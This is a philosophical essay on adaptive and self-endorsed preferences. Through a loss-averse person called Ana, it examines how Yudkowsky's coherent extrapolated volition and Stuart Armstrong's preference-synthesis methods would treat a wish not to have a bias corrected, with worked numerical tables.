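A hungry fox can't reach some grapes, decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. In *Sour Grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster (1983) calls this an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted to what is available. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he expects to go without them, so Elster doubts that the fox's preferences can justify keeping them from him.

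Here the fox's circumstances produce his preference, so the removal test has to change those circumstances instead of taking away one of his dispositions. We lower the vine and see whether he still thinks the grapes are sour.

Deprivation can also produce a self-sealing endorsement in the strict sense. Suppose a wife has learned to defer to her husband about everything. When someone asks her whether she should defer so much, she asks him, and he says yes. She sincerely approves of her deference, but only because she defers to him on that question too. Unlike Ana, she has never weighed the matter herself.

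Elster contrasts the fox with people who deliberately train themselves to want less, as Stoics and Buddhists do. They act on a meta-preference for desires that fit the world, whereas a drive changes the fox's desires "behind his back". Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, develops this contrast, arguing that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy because they come from covert influences, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains them. The fox could hardly go on believing that the grapes are sour if he realized why he believed it. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed this way.

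Colburn's criterion would not identify Ana's case, because an endorsement can be self-sealing even when the person is aware of the bias behind it. Ana can do the calculation, see that her λ is what makes the treatment unattractive, and still refuse it. The people who admitted to Cusimano and Lombrozo that their moral views had influenced their beliefs, and who thought that this was right, were also aware of the influence.

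Nebel looks instead at what the person prefers. He discusses the philosopher Dale Dorsey's example of Erin, who fails as a dancer, becomes a painter and teaches herself to prefer painting. Dorsey thinks her new preference doesn't make painting better for her, because which of two lives is better can't depend on which is more likely to happen. Nebel finds this too strict. For example, a country that already uses feet and pounds may do best to keep them because switching is expensive. He accepts that wanting what one can get has advantages, such as less frustration, but these are reasons to have the preference and don't make painting the better life.

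On Nebel's view, Erin's preference may or may not be sound, but a woman who has come to prefer being dominated is mistaken, because domination gives her reasons not to want it, whatever she feels. He can therefore criticize some adaptive preferences without criticizing them all. His view also requires someone to judge what is good for such a woman without relying on her word.

### The reasoner who is always wrong

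Most people expect things that have happened often to happen again. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines beings who expect the opposite. Their predictions keep failing, and when asked why they still reason this way, they answer, "Because it's never worked for us before!"

The answer Yudkowsky's beings give follows from their assumptions. Suppose someone draws nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. If the maker of the urn fixed the chance of red at random, with every value equally likely, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11, because the draws suggest that red is rare. If the urn started with ten red and ten white balls and nobody puts any back, the chance is 7/11, because seven of the remaining eleven are red. The same draws can therefore lower or raise the chance of red, depending on what one assumes about the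 urn. Yudkowsky's beings treat the world like the second urn, so they think their method's successes are still to come.

The beings' approval of their method is self-sealing, since they would see its failures as a reason to drop it if they reasoned as we do. But ordinary people trust induction because it has worked, which is itself an inductive argument. If they stopped reasoning inductively, they would no longer see its past success as a reason to trust it. The removal test therefore gives the same result for the best method of prediction we have and for one that always fails.

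Yudkowsky doesn't think anyone can justify induction from nothing. He distinguishes between assuming something without question and examining it as hard as possible, even if the examination has to rely on it. A sheet of paper might carry two sentences, one stating that everything on the sheet is true and the other that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The sheet supports itself, but we can't explain how the mass of helium could have influenced what is on it. We can explain how brains came to learn from experience, because natural selection would have eliminated creatures that drew the opposite lessons. Yudkowsky admits that we rely on those same brains when we accept this explanation.

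He also observes that people who abandon a religion begin by noticing, while they still believe, that prayers go unanswered. So a state of mind that approves of itself can still come to look bad by its own standards.

Experience can discredit Ana's forecast of her own pain in a similar way, but her λ makes no prediction that could fail.

### Love fails the test too

A father approves of putting his daughter first. If he stopped loving her but was otherwise unchanged, he would probably stop thinking that she had a special claim on his time. His approval is as self-sealing as Ana's, or as that of Frankfurt's willing addict, who would stop approving of his craving if he lost it. Compassionate people likewise approve of compassion partly because they are compassionate. If this kind of dependence were enough to discredit an endorsement, it would discredit people's endorsement of most of what they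 care about.

An endorsement that depends on a bias is not independent evidence for that bias. Suppose a procedure gives the father's love a weight of 10, then adds 5 because he approves of it. If he approves only because of that love, the procedure has counted it twice. Armstrong's formulas have to prevent this kind of feedback. Leaving out the extra 5 is fair to the father, but the double counting is no reason to reduce the original 10.

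To tell the father from the addict, a procedure needs to know more than where their approval comes from.

**A reason that others can see.** Someone who doesn't love the girl can still understand that children need an adult who puts them first. Others can also check Ana's belief that loss-averse people take better care of things. The addict may have no reason that would appeal to someone without the craving. Still, an outsider may fail to see a real good. Bostrom and Ord imagine early ancestors of humans debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. Those ancestors could not have foreseen poetry or science, let alone known what these would be worth.

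**The views of people who have lived both ways.** *Preference Discovery* gives the example of one of its own authors, who had always assumed that celeriac was unpleasant until she tried it and liked it. The paper's model implies that people can rank things wrongly all their lives, especially things they expect to dislike, because they never try them. In such cases the aversion persists because it prevents the experience that would correct it. This may be true of Ana if she has never let herself take a good bet.

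But living differently can also change what a person values. Nebel notes that a disability may lead someone to projects and relationships she would not now give up, and that she may reasonably value her life more than she would have beforehand. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from the standpoint of one time and unobjectionable from that of another. So contentment after a change is weak evidence, as it was for Ana and Ben.

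People who want to go back are more informative. If many people who lost their loss aversion missed it, while few who acquired it wanted to be rid of it, that would count in favor of loss aversion. Willingness to change is especially informative in someone who resists change. Ana, whose λ is 2.5, accepts a treatment only if its gains are more than 2.5 times its losses, so her acceptance would tell us much more than her refusal does. *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013) proves a related result in economics. Under certain conditions, a series of changes that each look like an improvement never leads people with adaptive preferences back to where they started. Their welfare can therefore still be compared even though their preferences shift.

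**A value's origin can undermine our endorsement of it.** Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, ask readers to imagine learning that their belief that baobab trees are native to Australia came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief might still be true, but they would no longer have grounds for it. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to values. Their premises are that natural selection shaped a value and that natural selection doesn't track what is truly valuable, and their conclusion is that we are not justified in holding that value.

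The comparison with the pill works best for someone who claims to have recognized a truth. If the manager who favors his own ethnic group thinks its members deserve the jobs more, it matters a great deal whether an old tribal instinct gave him that idea. If Ana says only that she minds losses and wants to go on minding them, she isn't claiming to have discovered anything, so it is less clear what a history of her λ could undermine. But Dale and Saad warn that values which depend on people's attitudes are not completely safe from this kind of challenge. On some theories, a moral claim is correct if it would survive informed reflection, and learning about its evolutionary origins might make people give it up. Ana's wish is vulnerable in the same way if she would drop it on learning where it came from.

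Debunking arguments are also hard to limit to their intended targets. Dale and Saad describe an AI that learns to reject people's bias in favor of their own species because that bias stems from tribal tendencies. The AI might then reject other beliefs with the same source, perhaps including justified beliefs about the importance of friends and family. So if the manager's endorsement and the father's share an origin, only a reason that others can assess, such as the child's need for her father, can distinguish them.

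### Approving of reason

Singling out biases may seem unfair, since every endorsement comes from some disposition. People approve of thinking clearly, for example, because they are disposed to think, and would stop approving if they lost that disposition. Yudkowsky accepts this point because he thinks nobody can examine their own mind without using it.

But imagining someone without a disposition gives very different results in different cases. A person who couldn't reason at all would have no opinion about reasoning or anything else. Ben isn't loss averse, but he can still assess Ana's treatment, and he values it at +50. Love is between these two cases. A man with no children can understand a good deal about why a father puts his daughter first, though perhaps not if he has never loved anyone.

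Being able to ask Ben doesn't make him right. His equal weighting of gains and losses is a disposition too, and he and Ana agree about everything the treatment would do. An extrapolation procedure will get Ben's answer if it lowers Ana's λ before asking what she wants, and her current answer if it doesn't, so whoever designs the procedure has to decide whether to lower λ first.

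## How does coherent extrapolated volition treat a wish not to be corrected?

Suppose Ana goes beyond approving of her loss aversion and forbids anyone to correct it. She could be forbidding four things, and an AI that only runs a computer model of her and acts on the results breaks two of them:

| What Ana may be forbidding | What would break the ban | Does the AI break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing her | Giving her a treatment that lowers her λ | No |
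| Telling her | Explaining to her that losses hurt less than she thinks | No |
| Consulting a corrected version of her | Predicting what she would choose if her λ were 1 | Yes |
| Acting on what that version wants | Taking a risk on her behalf that she would refuse | Yes |

CEV relies on models of this kind. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wants the AI to estimate what a person would think if she gained knowledge, spent a year thinking, and had fifty years to grow up. The AI only estimates these changes, so Ana keeps her λ of 2.5 and need not hear about the estimate. Yudkowsky thinks it would hurt people if a CEV argued with them or showed them its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies.

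This should satisfy some people who refuse correction. The widower doesn't want anyone to shorten his grief, and predicting how he would feel without it doesn't shorten it. But the AI might still do something to him when it acts on its results, and anyone who hates being second-guessed will object to the model itself.

The difference between modeling people and changing them could also disappear. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that a sufficiently detailed model of a person would itself be a person. Lowering the model's λ would then change someone who presumably objects as strongly as Ana does. An AI could use only nonsentient models, but he worries that this might make its predictions less accurate or systematically biased.

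### Spread, muddle and distance

CEV would not place Ana's bets for her, because Yudkowsky wants it to act on wishes that people largely share and to leave the details of their lives alone. Her loss aversion matters when the AI has to decide something for everybody. For example, a project might have an even chance of making each person 200 better off or 100 worse off. For Ana, this is the same gamble as her coin toss, worth −25 with a λ of 2.5 and +50 with a λ of 1.

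How much her opposition counts depends on her volition, meaning what she would want after the extrapolation as opposed to what she decides now. Yudkowsky describes volitions with three measures, which he calls ad hoc:

- Spread is how unpredictable the volition is. A person might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, for reasons that no one can calculate.
- Muddle is how far it contradicts itself. A muddled person would not want the banana if he got it, and would complain if he didn't.
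- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as she is today. At a short distance she would readily agree. At a medium distance she would need long education and argument first, and at a long distance she could make no sense of it at all.

A wish counts for less the more muddle and spread it has. A minor, muddled preference shared by 60% of humanity might be outweighed by a strong, clear preference held by 10%. Ana's refusal of a single toss has little of either, since she has heard the argument and keeps giving the same answer.

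Her position is weaker if the project comes in two rounds, because she rejects each toss by itself but accepts the pair. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of CEV, discusses a similar problem in which someone prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. An AI could predict what he would ask for after learning that his preferences are circular. If the prediction varied wildly with how someone explained this to him, the AI could fall back on simpler help, such as letting him choose his own toppings and making sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

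### The diamond in box B

Yudkowsky explains the clause "if we knew more" with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. If he knew this, Fred would ask for box B, so box B is what he wants in the relevant sense, and giving him box A would not help him.

In another version, Fred adamantly refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong about this sort of thing. Yet he would be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition in this case muddled.

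He doesn't say that the AI should give Fred box B, because muddle only reduces the weight of what Fred wants. Fred's indignation is what makes him muddled, since he expects the diamond but forbids the one thing that would get it for him. If he would shrug at an empty box and say that he had wanted to trust his own guess, his refusal would be consistent.

One way to examine a ban on correction is to predict how the person would react to learning what they had lost by it. Take a newlywed who doesn't want to hear the odds of divorce, and suppose the marriage later ends. If he would blame his friends for not warning him, his ban was muddled. If he would say that he would rather have had five years of faith in the marriage, the ban expressed something he values.

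Ana's forecast of her own pain is like Fred's guess about the boxes. If she opposes the project only to spare herself pain, and would be annoyed to learn that losing hurts much less than she expected, then she is muddled when she forbids anyone to check her forecast.

In a 2026 essay, *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, the LessWrong writer Habryka guesses that almost nobody who had learned everything relevant would want to keep a false belief, at least one with major implications, because true beliefs are so useful. He concedes that a lasting preference for false beliefs would weaken his case that most people's extrapolated values are benign. A commenter raised a different difficulty with the example of a zealot who wants sinners to burn in hell. The wish may have started from a belief about God, but by now the burning may be part of his idea of justice, so extrapolating what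 he would want if he "knew more" could correct the belief without changing the wish.

### Fred hates Steve

The clause about being "more the people we wished we were" is the one that deals with dispositions. Fred has decided to kill Steve and gives as his reason that Steve hurts people. Yudkowsky supposes that an AI can look inside Fred's mind, where it finds the following:

- Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and the stated reason is a rationalization.
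- Fred believes that hatred is never a good enough reason to kill.
- He hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. This wish would grow stronger over the years, even after he realized that there are no such beings.
- If his hatred diminished, he would reject his plan and be horrified by his earlier self.

Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is no part of Fred's volition. He counts this as a medium-distance conclusion.

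Fred's horror would be a weak reason by itself, since Ana would also approve of a lower λ once she had one. But unlike Ana, Fred already wants the change, because he wants to stop hating people. He resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and the AI is using one of his own wishes to set aside another.

Ana has no such wish. If she were more the person she wished to be, she would be just as loss averse. This clause therefore protects any bias that a person approves of. It would also protect Fred's hatred if he were proud of it, unless the hatred depended on a false belief about Steve.

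Arbital's version replaces the clause with a condition that we know ourselves perfectly and have better self-control or more ability to change ourselves. That helps the unwilling addict, who lacks only the power to do what he wants, but it gives Ana a power she has no wish to use. If she has a faint wish to be more rational, better self-control could mean that this wish overrides her dislike of losses, or that her settled dislike of losses overrides the wish, which may be only a passing urge to please economists. The page acknowledges further questions about which parts of a self should control the others.

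### Which Ana answers?

CEV also has a clause about such approval, "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated." Yudkowsky explains that a person's volition should include only the desires and traits that she would want it to include. So the AI has to find out whether Fred wants a given desire to count before it works out what sort of AI he would want.

This seems to favor Ana. She wants her loss aversion to count and wants nobody to consult a version of her that lacks it, and both are wishes about how the extrapolation should go. But the AI has to ask some version of her how she wants to be extrapolated, and her answer depends on which version it asks.

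If the AI asks Ana as she is now, she refuses any correction, so the ban holds and the AI treats the project as worth −25 to her. The ban also covers her forecast, so the AI must leave that alone too, even though it contains a plain mistake about how much losing hurts.

If the AI lowers Ana's λ to 1 before asking whether she refuses the correction, she values the project at +50 and sees no point in the ban. But the AI has already removed her reason for refusing, so her approval could not count.

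Some of Yudkowsky's remarks favor asking the present Ana what counts as a bias. He says that extrapolation must start from the current self, and that one can't ask people which definition of "flongy" they would choose if they were flongier. By the same reasoning, the AI can't ask a less biased Ana, because it would need to know what counts as a bias to construct her.

Alignment Forum's *Normative extrapolated volition*, a companion page on the moral theory behind CEV, also argues that if a pill made you want to kill people, killing would not become right, because the standard for what is right comes from your mind as it actually is. If someone has set Ana's λ to 1, she looks rather like a person who has taken such a pill. However, the page also says that the standard includes the conditions people "would endorse" for telling valid arguments from those that merely change their minds. It is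 unclear whether this means the conditions Ana endorses today or those she would endorse after hearing more.

There is also a strong argument against letting the present self decide everything. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Many would have been appalled that the federal government had ended slavery in every state, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If a person's refusal were final, a slaveholder could block any correction by refusing to hear the case against slavery.

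### Knowledge before wishes

Yudkowsky's text suggests a sequence of steps that falls between these two extremes. Nobody can ask what definition of wisdom a wiser person would choose without first defining "wiser", but Yudkowsky thinks the AI can ask what definition a person would choose if she knew more and thought faster. It can then ask the resulting wiser self the same question, while tracking how far she has moved from the original person. On this reading, the AI adds knowledge and thinking time without asking permission, and only then asks which traits should count.

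For Ana, the three orders give these results, assuming as before that losing really hurts her 1.5 times as much as winning pleases her:

| Who decides what counts | Weight on losses | Value of the project |
|---|---|---|
| Ana as she is now | 2.5 | −25 |
| Ana after learning how losses feel, if she only wants to avoid pain | 1.5 | +25 |
| Ana after learning how losses feel, if she wants to protect what she has regardless | 2.5 | −25 |
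| Ana after somebody lowers her λ | 1 | +50 |

The middle rows seem to be the best reading of the essay, and they fit the distinction between Ana's forecast and her values. If her ban covers being told things, they also break it, though only in the model. "Thought faster" should not remove her λ either, because Yudkowsky uses the phrase to mean giving a person's existing ways of thinking more time and computing power, and the American surveys gave no sign that loss aversion comes from poor thinking.

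But it is not always easy to decide whether people should first gain knowledge or the power to change themselves. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a reply to Habryka's essay, imagines Hitler gaining both perfect knowledge and the power to alter his own mind. If the knowledge comes first, he discovers that the Jews did not cause what he blamed them for, and he stops hating them. If the power comes first, he may make his hatred permanent because he fears that his values will drift. The post argues for starting with knowledge, but notes that people who reason badly will misread what they learn, and that making them reason better already means changing them.

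One commenter on the post replied that CEV should consider every order and treat disagreement between the results as spread. This avoids choosing an order but, as the commenter acknowledged, leaves open how to weight the results. Another commenter argued that a Hitler who shields his hatred from the facts hasn't really finished extrapolating. That is a good answer for hatred based on a false belief, but it doesn't work for Ana once she has corrected her forecast, because she has no facts left to face.

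Could the AI just repeat the question until the answers stopped changing? Yudkowsky allows the evaluation to continue in this way until it settles. Recall the treatment that would bring Ana gains of 150 and losses of 100. With a given λ it is worth

150 − λ × 100,

which is zero when λ is 1.5. Above that figure she keeps her loss aversion however often the AI asks. Below it she takes the treatment, and then doesn't want to go back. So the process settles in two different places, depending on where it starts. If learning the facts brought her weight on losses to about 1.5, a tiny difference in the model could send her either way, which is a case of spread.

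Yudkowsky foresaw something similar for whole procedures. Different starting definitions of volition might lead to different end points, each best by its own standard, and he was content with that as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live. He is more cautious about a single person or population with several stable end points. In a remark quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he says the AI should keep acceptable options open instead of choosing among them. The AI could follow this advice by leaving Ana's λ alone. But if the project can only start this year, the AI can't keep that option open, and waiting amounts to siding with the Ana who refuses.

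### What shelters a refusal

Several features of CEV give some protection to people who refuse correction, though none was designed for Ana's case.

The most useful rule is that it should be harder for the AI to do things for people than to hold back. In Yudkowsky's view, distance and spread should weaken an extrapolated self's "do this" much faster than its "don't do that." Suppose our far-off future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now, but a decent reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

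This helps Ana, because a corrected Ana would be telling the AI to go ahead with the project. It helps the widower too, since a corrected widower would be recommending a pill. But it works against Fred, whose better self would be telling him not to kill Steve, and probably against the manager who favors his own ethnic group, whose better self might tell him to stop turning other people away. The rule protects people from interventions in the name of their future selves. It doesn't protect whatever they happen to want now. (It also has something in common with loss aversion, although Yudkowsky's reason is how little we can trust the commands of a self we don't understand.)

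Yudkowsky proposes a stricter rule for everyday life. A friend should not extrapolate Fred's wishes beyond the point where Fred would readily agree, and if Fred says that he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it." Ana said almost exactly this to the economist. But the rule exists because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives for their own good, and Yudkowsky doesn't extend it to a powerful AI. He thinks that if Fred ordered a genie to stop arguing and grant a wish that would kill Fred, granting it would be close to murder.

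Yudkowsky intends CEV to shut itself down, or replace itself with something else, if people's extrapolated volitions oppose putting extrapolated volitions into effect. He mentions people who would not want a mere machine without an immortal soul to predict them. The AI would discover this and fail harmlessly. But the AI has to predict people to discover their objection, so it breaks a ban on consulting models of them before it can obey the ban. The objection also has to survive the extrapolation, and enough people have to share it, so Ana can't stop the procedure alone.

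Yudkowsky wouldn't write a bill of rights into the AI from the start, even one with a right to refuse correction, though he guesses that a successor to CEV would contain one. If he wrote down ten rights, he expects he would get at least three wrong, and he thinks that programmers who fix the outcome in advance are taking over the world. In a mailing-list message on *Collective Volition* (2004), he explained that the AI should work out what extrapolated humanity would decide, as well as what it would want. Those decisions may include changing the procedure itself, so Ana's ban could become a rule if most people, better informed, still wanted one like it.

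Ana remains free to disagree with the result. Yudkowsky gives a CEV no moral authority and says he would have no obligation to change his own opinions to match it. That is some comfort to someone who minds being told what she thinks, but it doesn't address an objection to the AI acting on the result.

### What changed after 2004

Yudkowsky revised part of this scheme within two days, before he published the essay. He had been treating CEV both as a way to find out what humanity wants to build and as a description of a good world to live in. He came to think that the rules on coherence and influence, including the one favoring "don't do that", belonged mainly to the description of a good world. He might still use them in the initial procedure, but not if they made it too hard for people to agree on something better. Ana's best protection is therefore one of the parts he was least sure of keeping.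 He didn't drop it completely, since the essay's question-and-answer section still mentions vetoes by distant future selves.

He also wrote that he might abandon CEV in 2005, and some readers have taken such remarks to mean that he did. Arbital's later page instead presents CEV as the ideal goal for a superintelligence that its makers could align perfectly, but as much too difficult for a first attempt.

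That page also describes a case in which the AI would delete a wish about the procedure. Before everyone's CEV takes effect, the extrapolated volitions of the people who contributed to the project would vote to accept or reject it. If an extrapolated person worries about this check, the AI should remove the worry and proceed as though she had never had it, because otherwise the prospect of the vote could influence what people appear to want. That reason is sensible, and the instruction covers only one kind of concern, but it does not require the AI to find out first whether the person would want her concern to count.

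## How does Armstrong's preference synthesis weigh approval of a bias?

Stuart Armstrong would treat Ana's approval of her loss aversion as one of her preferences and add it to the others. CEV's result depends on which better-informed version of Ana it uses, whereas Armstrong tries to stay close to Ana as she is now. In the first version of his proposal, from 2016, her approval is decisive. In the 2018 and 2019 versions, a stronger wish can outweigh it.

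Armstrong wants a result that is consistent and not too far from the person's starting values, because he worries about where repeated self-improvement leads. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he imagines wanting to be more compassionate, becoming so, and then wanting to go further. After enough rounds he values insects as much as humans, then rocks as much as humans, and finally he gets rid of the humans because they damage mountains. He therefore distrusts methods that stop only when a person's values and meta-preferences agree, since very simple values can easily be consistent.

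### Only a bias if she thinks so

In *Learning (meta-)preferences* (2016), Armstrong started from the preferences that a person's choices reveal and corrected them with a bias term. The person's higher-order preferences determine this term entirely, so a habit is a bias only if she regards it as one at some level. She may object to an influence on her decisions, such as prejudice or worry, or she may want her decisions to have a property they lack, such as consistency over time.

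This rule leaves Ana's λ at 2.5 because she has heard the case against it and still approves of it. The rule also removes the craving of Frankfurt's unwilling addict but not that of the willing addict.

When preferences at different levels conflict, the higher-level one takes precedence. Someone may want to stop procrastinating, but a third-order preference for imagination can override part of that wish. In Armstrong's other example, a person wants her choices not to depend on the options she turns down, but approves of politely taking the second-largest slice of cake. He stopped at meta-meta-meta-preferences because the process might never reach a stable answer with unlimited levels.

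Armstrong thought it might be better to weigh the levels against each other, but he didn't yet see how. Under strict precedence, even a faint higher-level wish overrides the preferences below it, so the mother who wishes she cared about all children equally would lose her special love for her son. The rule also doesn't decide between two wishes at the same level. If Ana wants to keep her loss aversion and also wants to be free of bias, she needs a third-order view about which wish should count.

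### Weights instead of ranks

Armstrong introduced weights in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018). He wanted an "adequate" result, which must not be disastrous by the person's current values. Any strong value or meta-value must also strongly influence the result, unless her other values point strongly the other way. This second condition guarantees Ana's approval some influence if she holds it strongly, but doesn't guarantee that it will prevail.

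Each value gets a weight based on how far the person accepts it. A value can also endorse other values, on a scale from −1 to 1. At the end, the AI multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

An endorsement of −1 is a wish that the other value should not count, not a wish for its opposite. Someone who says "I'm not worried about my weight" doesn't want to be fat, so her statement can reduce her desire to be slim to zero but not below it. Similarly, Ana's wish to be free of bias could at most cancel her loss aversion, not make her enjoy losing money.

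The AI sets the weight of each value by averaging how strongly Ana holds it today and how strongly it predicts she would hold it in various futures, with nearer dates counting for more. At the discount rate Armstrong suggests, an opinion she will hold in about two years counts half as much as one she holds now.

This lets the method catch some mistakes. Armstrong's example is a man who wants to be slim because he thinks it will make him happier or raise his status. The AI predicts how he would react to being slim without those benefits, then gives slimness a low weight and the benefits a high one. If Ana avoids losses only because she overestimates how much they hurt, the AI could likewise give "avoid pain" a high weight and "avoid losses" a lower one.

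But the result depends on which futures the AI includes. People who have never thought about liposuction may oppose it if they first hear that lazy people use it to cheat, and accept it if they first hear that efficient people use it to optimize. Armstrong excludes futures in which the person never thinks about the question or the AI has steered her opinion. He calls the exact definition of which futures count vitally important and admits that he doesn't have one. It would have to specify, for example, whether the AI may include futures in which Ana has taken the treatment that lowers her λ to 1.

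### Six orderings

Values that endorse each other create a problem. Suppose that Ana's loss aversion, L, has a weight of 1 and her wish to keep it, K, has a weight of 0.5. K endorses L at +1, and L endorses K at +1. If each gains whatever weight the other has, then

L = 1 + K and K = 0.5 + L,

which gives L = 1.5 + L. No number satisfies this. An AI that kept updating the two weights would raise them forever.

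Armstrong's solution has two parts. He sets every value's endorsement of itself to zero. Then he puts the values in some order and adjusts each one using only those that come before it:

adjusted weight of v = max(0, weight of v + the sum of θ(u, v) × adjusted weight of u),

where u runs over the earlier values and θ(u, v) is u's endorsement of v. He does this for every possible order and averages the results. He presents the rule as a workable device and tells readers that the mathematics contains "no real insight."

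Ana also wishes to be free of bias. This preference, F, has a weight of 0.8. K endorses L at +1, F endorses both K and L at −1, and L endorses nothing for now. F stays at 0.8 throughout because neither K nor L affects it.

| Order | Loss aversion (L) | "Keep it" (K) |
|---|---|---|
| L, K, F | 1 | 0.5 |
| L, F, K | 1 | 0.5 − 0.8, raised to 0 |
| K, L, F | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.5 |
| K, F, L | 1 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.7 | 0.5 |
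| F, L, K | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 0.5 − 0.8, raised to 0 |
| F, K, L | 1 − 0.8 + 0 = 0.2 | 0.5 − 0.8, raised to 0 |
| Average | 4.6 / 6 ≈ 0.77 | 1.5 / 6 = 0.25 |

The floor of zero matters in the last order. Without it, K would have a weight of −0.3 when it adjusted L, and Ana's approval of her loss aversion would count against that aversion.

To see what 0.77 means for the coin toss, suppose that a weight of 1 on L stands for all the extra weight Ana gives to losses. The toss is worth +50 to someone who treats gains and losses equally and −25 to Ana, so with a weight of w on L it is worth

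50 − 75w.

At 0.77 the toss is worth −7.5, and the AI would still refuse it for her. If we delete K and keep F, L averages 0.6 and the toss is worth +5, so in this case her approval determines whether the AI refuses or accepts.

If we delete F and keep K, L averages 1.25, which corresponds to a λ of about 2.9. Oddly, the procedure makes Ana more loss averse, even though she asked to stay as she is. With this λ, she would turn down a chance to win 270 or lose 100, which she would currently accept. This happens because the formula converts her wish to keep the bias into extra weight on it. A designer could avoid this by letting K cancel objections to L without raising L above its original weight.

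Now let L endorse K at +1 again, so that Ana's loss aversion supports her wish to keep it. K rises to 3.2 / 6, or about 0.53, but L stays at 0.77. If L comes before K in the order, the AI has already fixed L's weight when it adjusts K's, and if L comes after K, L can't change K's weight at all. The same holds for any number of values. Everything that adjusts a value comes before it in the order, so a value can't raise its own weight by endorsing the values that endorse it.

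This prevents runaway feedback, but not the double counting that comes with a self-sealing endorsement. If Ana approves of her loss aversion only because she is loss averse, avoiding the double count would mean setting K to zero, which lowers L to 0.6. To do that, the AI would have to know what caused the approval, but Armstrong's rule uses only the approval's strength.

### When one wish is about another

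By 2019 Armstrong had turned the proposal into a research agenda. He now looked for preferences in the small mental models people use when they think about a choice, such as whether to go to the cinema alone or with a friend. The AI combines these preferences using default rules, which a person's strong meta-preferences can override. The person has no veto over the outcome, because some of what she wants may rest on false beliefs.

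A higher-level preference no longer always overrides a lower-level one. Armstrong says that a vague desire to meet some formal standard need not overrule a strong love for a particular person. So the mother's wish to be impartial might only slightly weaken her special love for her son, whereas the 2016 rule would have removed it.

*Full toy model for preference learning*, a worked example of the agenda, applies the method to an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. The robot has some badly designed preferences about a conveyor belt, and a meta-preference that only preferences about the bins should matter. This meta-preference cancels the rewards connected with the belt, even though it looks too weak to do so, because it acts on the weights of the belt preferences, which are small. The size of the rewards makes no difference. Another meta-preference, for treating eggs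 and cubes alike, moves the weights closer together but isn't strong enough to make them equal.

Likewise, whether Ana's wish to be free of bias removes her loss aversion would depend on how strongly she holds each, not on how much money the loss aversion costs her.

In this version each meta-preference may refer only to those below it, and the AI works from the top down. F is partly about K, so F comes first, then K, then L. This is the last of the six orders in the table, where K falls to 0, L falls to 0.2, and the toss is worth +35.

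But Ana might see things the other way around. Perhaps she thinks that her wish to be free of bias is only a wish to please economists, and that it shouldn't count. Then K opposes F, and K comes first. The next table applies both methods to each possibility, assuming that the 2019 version adds and subtracts weights as the 2018 version does:

| Which wish opposes the other | All orders averaged (2018) | Top down (2019) |
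|---|---|---|
| "Be free of bias" opposes "keep it" | L = 0.77, toss −7.5 | L = 0.2, toss +35 |
| "Keep it" opposes "be free of bias" | L = 0.93, toss −20 | L = 1.2, toss −40 |
| Neither | L = 0.85, toss about −14 | L = 0.7, toss −2.5 |
| Both | L = 0.85, toss about −14 | No order is possible |

The top-down method gives a result that depends heavily on which of her wishes Ana happens to direct at the other. The average depends on this much less. Armstrong might reply that neither result is a disaster. He accepts that small changes in the method may lead to very different outcomes, and asks only that all of them be acceptable by the person's present standards. That requirement is reasonable for a coin toss, but less reassuring when someone's grief or love is at stake.

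The figures are also correct only if Ana's wish to be free of bias applies to loss aversion. Armstrong points out that such a wish includes the person's own idea of what a bias is. If Ana's idea covers prejudice and bad arithmetic but not her dislike of losses, F does not affect L, and L goes back up to 1.25. Her idea may be too vague to settle this. In the 2019 interview, Armstrong said the vagueness of people's values is harder to deal with than their contradictions. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he put the problem of extending concepts to new cases at "the very center" of preventing disaster from AI.

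*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* questions whether people's views on such matters deserve this much influence, because people often make statements about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them. The Ohio experiment offers some support for this objection, since the subjects broke the axioms they had chosen about as often as those they had declined.

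### Loops and all-or-nothing wishes

Some meta-preferences are about the method of synthesis, and these can also apply to themselves. "I want a simple moral system" is itself a simple preference. If the AI responds by giving simple preferences more weight, this one gains weight too, which gives the AI a reason to simplify further. "I want complexity in my values" is also a simple preference, so if the AI acted on it by favoring complex preferences, this one would lose weight.

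Ana could wish to keep all her attitudes exactly as they are, including this wish itself. Setting self-endorsement to zero stops the wish from directly supporting itself, and the averaging rule stops it from gaining support through other values. Neither step helps when a wish changes the rules of the calculation.

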